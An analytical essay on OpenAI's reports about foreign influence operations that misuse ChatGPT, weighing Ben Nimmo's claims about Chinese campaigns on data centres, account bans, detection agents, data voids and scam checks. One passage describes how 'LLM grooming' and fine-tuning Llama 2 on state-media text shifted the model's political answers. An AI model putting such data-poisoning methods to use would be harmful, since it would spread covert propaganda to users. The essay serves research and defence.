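The June 2026 case fits Nimmo's hypothesis better. OpenAI banned a group of users who wrote to ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs (which disguise a user's location) and asked for posts written as if by Americans. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) traced them to what was probably the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The users had uploaded work reports about building believable personas, keeping backup accounts and making accounts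 last. One report analysed Facebook's groups, adverts and recommendation system in detail.

The people running the operation asked for comic strips about prices at a US power grid operator's capacity auctions, where the grid operator pays power stations to be available in future. They took the facts from a real regional newspaper. Fake accounts on X then posted the cartoons next to links to real news stories, with hashtags such as #capacityauction, and argued that ordinary families were paying for AI.

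The same users asked ChatGPT for insults against Li Ying, the dissident known as Teacher Li, whom the law enforcement user had also described harassing. The model refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks. Posing as Chinese immigrants in the United States, the users also wrote messages encouraging a former Chinese police officer to talk on YouTube about America's "dark side". Harassing Chinese dissidents during Beijing office hours is better evidence of whom they were working for than posting about electricity bills, which many people might do.

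The evidence is therefore strong for a Chinese origin, decent for a provincial government client, and weaker for involvement by higher levels of government. OpenAI published no instruction from any government to post about data centres, and a contractor that needed topical material for its American accounts could have picked the subject itself. Nimmo's caution about who was behind Stop News applies here too.

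OpenAI was less sure about the other group in the report, Tech and Tariffs. These users wrote like people in China's public security system, and one called their accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters. OpenAI couldn't establish which institution they belonged to. It also tied them to X accounts that falsely claimed that ChatGPT data had leaked, mainly because the accounts reposted and quoted the same things. Since OpenAI was investigating an attack on its own reputation, there is good reason to want an independent check of that link.

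Neither group's posts caught on. OpenAI put Tech and Tariffs in Category One of the Breakout Scale. CyberScoop reported ratings of One and Two for the two campaigns, so the data centre posts were presumably rated Two. That rating fits Nimmo's remark that the operators were active on both X and Facebook and nobody was picking up on it.

On the press call, Nimmo insisted that the debate had already existed and said OpenAI saw no signs that the operation had succeeded. He called the views of many participants on both sides "reasonable" and "sincerely held", but objected to a covert foreign operation posing as Americans.

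### Why the finding was contentious

OpenAI needs data centres, and local opposition had become a serious obstacle to building them. Such opposition blocked or delayed dozens of US projects worth over $150 billion in 2025, according to figures from Data Center Watch that The Next Web (2026) reported. CyberScoop wrote that OpenAI was "not a neutral party".

Powerful people were already blaming China for opposition to data centres. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, an NPR story, collected examples. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had said some of the opposition was "foreign-sourced dark money". Kevin O'Leary, a television investor behind a huge data centre project in Utah, claimed to have found two Chinese "cells" there. One was Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit with revenue of around $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. The other was a consultancy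 that helps Democratic candidates. Both denied the claim, and O'Leary didn't respond to NPR's requests for comment. The week before OpenAI's report came out, the chairman of the House energy committee asked for a briefing on Chinese influence in the debate.

In that setting, even a carefully worded finding would help one side. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) predicted in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes* that it would fuel such claims. TechSpot objected to OpenAI writing that the accounts "claimed" data centres were raising electricity prices, when Bloomberg had found increases of up to 267% near them. The complaint about tone is fair, but it doesn't affect the finding, because Nimmo judges whether an operation is deceptive, not whether its claims are false.

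Darren Linvill, who had questioned OpenAI's incentives in 2024, told NPR that his group at Clemson had looked for a coordinated Chinese campaign against data centres and "haven't found much". He said Chinese bots were posting little about the subject, and China's state media seemed more interested in promoting the country's own data centres. He thought the people arguing about it were "real people with real passions". This doesn't contradict OpenAI's findings, because outside researchers could easily miss an operation whose posts had three views. But it suggests that Data Center Bandwagon was a minor exception rather than the visible part of a larger campaign. CyberScoop reported that, according to researchers, state-backed groups readily latch onto genuine movements, and that others think this can make an operation look more effective than it is.

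Other people soon made stronger claims about the operators than OpenAI had. OpenAI had described a private company with provincial clients. Within five days, *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, described the operators as "working on behalf of Beijing", which suggests they were agents of the central government.

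Something similar happened at OpenAI's June session. Nicholson, the moderator, asked whether Americans were getting a taste of life in mainland China, where people "suddenly feel confused and oppose things that might deliver life-saving cures". He later spoke of foreign operatives "pouring kerosene on the flames". He joked that provincial officials meddling in American opinion was like Nebraska trying to disrupt the UK, but by the end he was describing a chain from high-level strategy in Beijing, through paid government officials, to frightened Americans, which was the summary that Nimmo corrected.

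Zhang's position was in between. He stressed that American criticism of data centres was much older than the operation, and that OpenAI didn't want to overstate its impact. But he also argued that China wanted to slow the building of American AI infrastructure, citing the Communist Party's latest five-year plan, which made AI a priority. Because the party works through orders from the top, he expected the same themes to appear elsewhere in the system. The plan does show that Beijing cares about AI, but it is weak evidence of an order about electricity bills.

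Nimmo's spoken remarks were much drier than the report, but he deserves only partial credit for restraint. According to CyberScoop, he wrote the report, which opens with OpenAI's mission to build "democratic AI" and warns of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics".

### More operations, better detection or more publicity?

Some of China's prominence reflects real activity. The cases involve different users, targets and methods, and Meta and the FBI had tied Spamouflage to Chinese law enforcement before OpenAI published anything. Nimmo said in October 2025 that OpenAI had disrupted "quite a lot" of Chinese activity over the previous nine months to a year. He said the same of Iran in that answer, and also described a prolific Russian operation.

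Detection probably also affects how often China appears, but it could raise or lower the count. Nimmo has known Spamouflage since 2019, and Zhang specialises in Chinese misuse and previously studied it at an Australian think tank. People who prompt in Simplified Chinese and post as Americans also leave a fairly distinctive trail. But Chinese operators have good domestic models that OpenAI can't monitor. In Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), Nimmo said that when operators spread their work over several models, investigators get "just a glimpse" of it. OpenAI may be finding an unusually large share of the Chinese operations that use ChatGPT and missing most of those that don't.

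Publicity is the easiest of the three to see. OpenAI's February 2026 report covered four influence operations, of which one was the Chinese campaign against critics and at least two were linked to Russia. Both Russia-linked operations got further than the posts about Takaichi. OpenAI put one at the top of Category Three and the other at the low end of Category Four. But Lyngaas wrote only about the Chinese case, and Bloomberg and CyberScoop also chose it for their headlines, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) and *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics*. This was a reasonable news judgement, since a police diary makes a better story than a content farm. As a result, someone who follows Nimmo through the press will hear more about China than someone who reads the reports.

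OpenAI also chooses what to report. It devoted its whole June 2026 report to two Chinese operations with almost no audience, on a subject close to its own business. Its next cases came from other countries, which suggests that it doesn't only want to talk about China. The August report was about the Russian accounts promoting the International Burke Institute. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts in influence operation* (Constantinescu, 2026) notes that 34 of the 36 institute articles OpenAI checked were copied from elsewhere, and that some of the associated Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. In October OpenAI exposed Bogus Bylines, from Iran, and Dark Clark, from Russia. Dark Clark got OpenAI's highest rating, so the furthest-reaching operation was Russian, even though China features most in Nimmo's briefings.

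Ranking countries by activity would require knowing how many operations OpenAI investigated from each, how many it chose not to publish, and how hard it looked for them. At the June session, Nicholson said the company had identified 61 misuse operations in a little over two years. He didn't break the total down by country, and it includes scams as well as propaganda.

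## Does AI help investigators more than propagandists?

Nimmo thinks investigators like him have gained more from AI than propagandists have. In 2024 he told both Bergengruen and Zakrzewski, "We can use magic too," which he calls a misquotation from Harry Potter. He told Zakrzewski that if there was an AI revolution going on, it was in the ability to scale up investigations. He gives four reasons: AI makes investigators much faster, operators who use it leave new clues, those operators come to depend on companies that can cut them off, and every exposure helps other defenders find more.

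### How much faster?

When Nimmo began tracking election operations in 2014, he had to scroll through Twitter for hours. By 2024, he told Bergengruen, he could feed material to a model and get an answer "in a couple of minutes", which made the work "orders of magnitude faster". He later told EUvsDisinfo that he used to spend hours going through social media accounts by hand, counting types of post and noting languages and behaviour. AI now did the same analysis "roughly 100 times faster", he said, with people checking the results.

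At OpenAI's June 2026 session, Nimmo described how he uses AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. In the past he had to search for an exact phrase, image or meme, because a search for anything that vaguely resembled Spamouflage would return about 99% false positives. Now he gives agents a rough description of what he wants, and other agents filter the false positives out of their findings. He also has Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, work on one investigation for a couple of hours while he works on another. Zhang said his agents sort through data while he sleeps, so he might start the day with five potential cases to review.

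These are impressions from investigators, who are probably right that their work has become much faster. But neither Nimmo nor OpenAI appears to have published the tasks, the baseline or the error rates behind "roughly 100 times". The figure also covers only part of the job. Other parts, such as testing innocent explanations and getting internal approval, still take human time. If analysing accounts takes up half of an investigation and AI makes it 100 times faster, the whole investigation goes about twice as fast. If it takes up 90%, the whole investigation goes about nine times as fast.

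The improvement in detection is even harder to judge. With 99% false positives, an investigator has to open about 100 leads to find one real operation. If the agents cut that rate to 50%, the investigator would open about two, but Nimmo gave no new rate. He also said investigators now see only the highest-confidence leads, and a filter that strict presumably removes some real operations too. OpenAI could measure the improvement on an old case whose full extent it knows by comparing how long investigators take, and how many accounts they miss, with and without the agents.

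Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been a bit more open about its methods. *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) credits two techniques from the company's earlier research papers, Clio and hierarchical summarization, with helping its team find patterns of misuse in large volumes of conversations.

Another example comes from outside the AI companies. In *The GoLaxy Revelations* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025), a Lawfare podcast, Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University recalled receiving about 400 pages of leaked Chinese documents. Goldstein doesn't read Mandarin and didn't want to send the documents to anyone else's servers, so he set up a language model on his own machine and fed them to it in chunks overnight. He soon realised that they described a propaganda system, and brought in Brett Benson, a colleague who reads Mandarin. With the model, Goldstein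 could tell that the documents mattered without first finding a translator, but he still needed an expert to work out what they meant.

### New disguises, new clues

Nimmo's favourite example of a disguise that backfired is from 2019, when he led the first open-source investigation into a large network of fake accounts with AI-generated faces. Until then, investigators could often expose a fake account by searching for its profile picture and finding the real person in it. The new faces came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an early kind of image generator, and matched no real person, so these searches found nothing.

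According to Nimmo's October 2025 talk for OpenAI, the investigators were a little alarmed for about a week. Then they noticed the eyes were always in the same position, whichever way the head was turned. If they laid five pictures on top of each other, all the eyes lined up. After one of his colleagues built a tool to find such faces at scale, using them went from a good way to hide to "a really, really good way to get caught".

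The operators of Bad Grammar, the Russian operation from early 2024, made a simpler mistake. They used ChatGPT to write comments for invented people, and on Telegram they posted the model's refusal to speak as Ethan Goldstein, a 57-year-old Jewish man. Nimmo told EUvsDisinfo that this post showed the operators were using AI, weren't proofreading and were trying to impersonate somebody.

Nimmo drew a general rule from cases like these: "whenever you're trying to hide a signal, you're creating another one by mistake." This is too strong, since he only sees the disguises that failed. The clues can also stop working. Nimmo said that searching for "as an AI language model" was a wonderful way to find fake accounts for a few months around the end of 2023, until the phrase became a meme and real people started posting it.

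AI-generated faces have also improved. Renée DiResta, a Georgetown University researcher who spoke on the same podcast as Goldstein, said that newer image generators can show one invented person in many poses and places, such as on holiday with an invented family. She described the pictures as indistinguishable from real ones. Investigators may find flaws in these pictures too, but their success with GAN faces doesn't guarantee it.

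Nimmo's claim is stronger when applied to accounts on the AI service than to the text and pictures. An operator who uses ChatGPT gives one more company's investigators a chance to notice the operation, however good the output looks. Nimmo is proud that OpenAI exposed quite a few operations that nobody had reported before. Anthropic's experience supports this. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's investigators connected about 70 apparently independent news sites, aimed at audiences in the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo, to a single Claude account. A reader of any one of those sites would have had little chance of discovering the connection.

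### Ten weeks of silence

Nimmo's best evidence that dependence on AI is a weakness is an operation that OpenAI named A2Z because it so often praised Azerbaijan. Its operators used OpenAI's models to invent personas, analyse other people's posts, and draft and proofread replies in many languages. In *Operation “A2Z”* (2024), OpenAI identified around 150 matching accounts on X and Facebook and thought there were probably hundreds. Before AI, an operation of that size would likely have needed a large team.

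OpenAI banned the operators in early June 2024, and the accounts it had identified stopped posting through the elections in the European Union, Britain and France. Some started again in late August. A few of the new posts looked AI-generated, but they hadn't come from OpenAI's models. The influence-for-hire business that Anthropic reported banning in April 2025 had used Claude to run more than 100 accounts on the same two platforms. Nimmo later called this "the same operation", while OpenAI wrote a little more cautiously that it was "linked to the same actor".

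The operation was disrupted for about ten weeks and displaced after that. The timing strongly suggests that the ban caused the silence, although OpenAI also shared information with other companies, which may have contributed. A silence during three election campaigns has some value, but probably not much here, because the largest following OpenAI found on X was 222 and typical posts got single-digit engagement.

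The operators don't seem to have come back weaker, either. They used Anthropic's Claude to decide when each account should like, share, comment on or ignore somebody else's post, and the accounts approached tens of thousands of real users, not all of whom necessarily answered. None of the content went viral. Anthropic then banned them too, and Nimmo said OpenAI didn't know where they had gone next.

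Even so, each move took the operators time and gave a new set of investigators a chance to catch them. Nimmo said in 2026 that he wants the inconvenience of getting caught to outweigh the convenience of using the model. This works best if the next supplier is also looking for these operations, and less well if a banned user can simply return. Anthropic, for example, found that one man in Bangladesh, mass-producing fake news in support of the Awami League party, had gone through 29 Claude accounts.

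### Comparing notes

Nimmo's example of how sharing information helps is about scams rather than propaganda. In late 2024, OpenAI banned a network that was using ChatGPT to write flirty comments for romance scams, and told Meta what it knew. Meta traced the activity to a new scam centre in Cambodia, took down far more than OpenAI had sent it, and sent back information that helped OpenAI find more scam centres. Meta publicly credited OpenAI with the first lead.

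This kind of exchange has helped with influence operations too. OpenAI began its investigation of Stop News after reading a Meta threat report. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes a network that wrote articles and comments on the US and UK elections. Meta confirmed for that report that an Instagram account had an Iranian connection. Each company has evidence the other lacks, because OpenAI can see what a user asks a model to write and Meta can see which accounts publish it.

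Nimmo told EUvsDisinfo that the biggest change in ten years was the growth in defenders. Hardly anyone worked on influence operations in 2014, and now there are many teams, including at AI companies. DiResta was much more pessimistic, telling Rozenshtein and colleagues that the capacity to detect operations had shrunk as the threat grew. The Stanford Internet Observatory, where she used to work with platforms to identify foreign networks, no longer existed, some platforms had cut their teams, and X charged $40,000 a month for data access that used to be free.

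Nimmo and DiResta are using different baselines. There are surely more investigators now than in 2014, but DiResta was comparing 2025 with the years just before it. Her complaint matters for Nimmo's argument because an AI company usually needs help from a social media platform, or from a researcher with access to one, to find the rest of a network.

### Three scam checks for every scam

Nimmo also counts ordinary users among the defenders. People ask ChatGPT millions of times a month whether a message is a scam. He described one message, sent from a number in the Asia-Pacific region to about 19 people in Britain, that offered £300 a day for clicking "like" on TikTok. According to ChatGPT's answer, TikTok doesn't recruit this way and a real employer wouldn't use so many emojis.

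In their 2025 conversation, Sciutto told Nimmo that people used ChatGPT to spot scams about three times as often as scammers used it, and Nimmo agreed. In the report they were discussing, OpenAI more cautiously estimated that scam checks were "up to three times" as common, and didn't explain how it had counted either kind of use.

Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that ChatGPT prevents more harm than it causes. A scammer can send one message to thousands of people, while each check usually protects one person. Scammers also hide what they are doing, so OpenAI may undercount them more than it undercounts people who openly ask for help. If checks number in the millions each month and outnumber scam uses by at most three to one, scammers are using ChatGPT at least hundreds of thousands of times a month, assuming OpenAI counts both the same way.

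Nimmo also acknowledged that the people most at risk may not use ChatGPT, and said OpenAI was trying to reach them through civil society groups. The checks still help the people who make them, but the ratio is weak evidence of whether AI helps investigators more than propagandists.

### Data voids or planted training data?

If propagandists can get chatbots to repeat their claims, AI could give them the audience they usually lack. In March 2025 the company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network of about 150 websites, in 33% of answers to relevant questions. A month earlier, the American Sunlight Project, a research group, had warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Researchers use the term "LLM grooming" for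 flooding the web with propaganda so that language models learn it or find it.

Nimmo thinks people often confuse what a model learned in training with what it finds by searching the web. Its training data stops at a certain date, and it has to search for anything later. If a chatbot cites a Pravda page that it found in a search, this doesn't show that anyone trained it on Pravda. He prefers to explain such citations by data voids, which are subjects with so little reliable material that a search returns whatever somebody has planted. He told EUvsDisinfo that ChatGPT cited credible sources such as EUvsDisinfo far more often than it cited covert operations, but he gave no figures.

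The study he cited, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, appeared in the Harvard Misinformation Review in 2025. On one day in April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, using four instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, nearly all of them from Copilot. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood.

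Almost all the citations came in response to narrow questions about topics only Pravda had covered, and hardly any in response to widely debunked claims. The researchers took this as evidence for data voids, because they would expect successful grooming to show up across all kinds of questions.

That is reasonable evidence about citations, but the 416 answers came from only 13 questions, and the researchers called their work preliminary. The two explanations can also both be true. A propagandist could look for data voids and fill them on purpose. The researchers couldn't rule this out, though they thought Pravda would then concentrate more on obscure subjects than it does. A test of citations also can't show what a model learned in training, because the model can repeat a claim it learned there without citing anything.

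Later research suggests that the training route matters more than Nimmo's answer implies. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, a large public collection of training text, for Chinese state-coordinated media. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total. They then trained Llama 2, an open model, further on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time when asked about Chinese politics in Chinese.

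The researchers couldn't run that experiment on commercial models, but nine annotators who didn't know the purpose of the comparison judged those models' Chinese answers more favourable to China's government than their English ones in about 75% of cases. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the audits on newer models and found the same pattern. The newer models also completed distinctive state media phrases from memory much more often.

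This finding doesn't refute Nimmo, because Waight and colleagues studied newspapers and broadcasters that governments openly control, not a covert network trying to poison a model, and Nimmo said the risk exists and needs monitoring. But it means that propaganda can influence a model through its training data, so the absence of Pravda links in a chatbot's answers is only partly reassuring.

Nimmo's remedy is to fill the voids by publishing reliable information, but that helps only if AI companies can collect it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) studied state-funded media in a large English-language web collection and found that the share of those pages from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all pages, while state-funded media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19%.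 Most of the recent jump in the controlled outlets' share happened because independent broadcasters blocked web crawlers, so some reliable publishers are making the voids larger.

Developers can also remove propaganda from training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers filter Russian-language data by topic because, they say, Russian law suppresses opposing views and leaves the web one-sided. Nimmo said only that OpenAI has teams working on data quality and that public lists of propaganda sites exist.

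### Who gains more?

There is a good argument for Nimmo's view that AI helps investigators more. AI mostly doesn't solve the operators' usual problem of finding readers, but it directly helps investigators, who had far more material than they could look through. The same improvement in speed should therefore help an investigator more than it helps somebody running fake accounts that nobody follows.

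But governments also use AI to investigate people. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reported that a Chinese religious affairs intelligence office had replaced "many teams of analysts" with a single office and an AI assistant, which produced thousands of investigations a month. This is surveillance rather than propaganda, but the gain is very similar to the one Nimmo describes, and the office may use it to find dissidents. Anthropic concluded that AI was also shifting the burden back onto defenders in cyberattacks, where speed matters more directly.

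Nimmo's team was also small in 2024, and it sees only what he calls "our little slice of the AI world". The biggest gap in that view is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. No company can watch those users or stop them with a ban like the one that silenced A2Z.

It is hard to say how many operators have switched to open models. The most direct evidence is the Chinese police user's mention of DeepSeek and Qwen running on local machines. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes Chinese-speaking hackers who researched using DeepSeek to automate phishing, but OpenAI couldn't confirm that they went ahead. Many operators still use monitored models. Anthropic's 2026 cases included staff at Russian state media, three Iranian propaganda bodies and a Turkish company with about 1,000 fake X accounts. They could presumably have used an open model but chose Claude,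 though Anthropic would not have seen operators who chose an open model instead.

The documents that Goldstein translated overnight came from GoLaxy, a company set up by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that gathers millions of pieces of social media data a day, profiles its targets, and creates messages and long-lasting fake personas for them. Nimmo describes most of the operations he has caught as old workflows with ChatGPT added. GoLaxy's system looks more like one designed around automation from the start, and the company might not need OpenAI at all.

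The documents mostly describe older kinds of AI. Goldstein and Benson inferred GoLaxy's move to language models partly from a DeepSeek partnership they found on its website. They don't know whether the system works. Some of the documents seem to be marketing, and the claims of success in Hong Kong come from GoLaxy itself. In Taiwan, the party that GoLaxy had targeted won the 2024 presidential election, although it might have won by more without the campaign. DiResta, who also read the documents, thought they showed that GoLaxy knew it was well behind Russia at engaging real people.

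GoLaxy may therefore be another operation with impressive technology and few readers. But it's a poor example of AI giving investigators the advantage, because no AI company caught it and no detection agent flagged its accounts. Benson said the documents came from a disgruntled employee.
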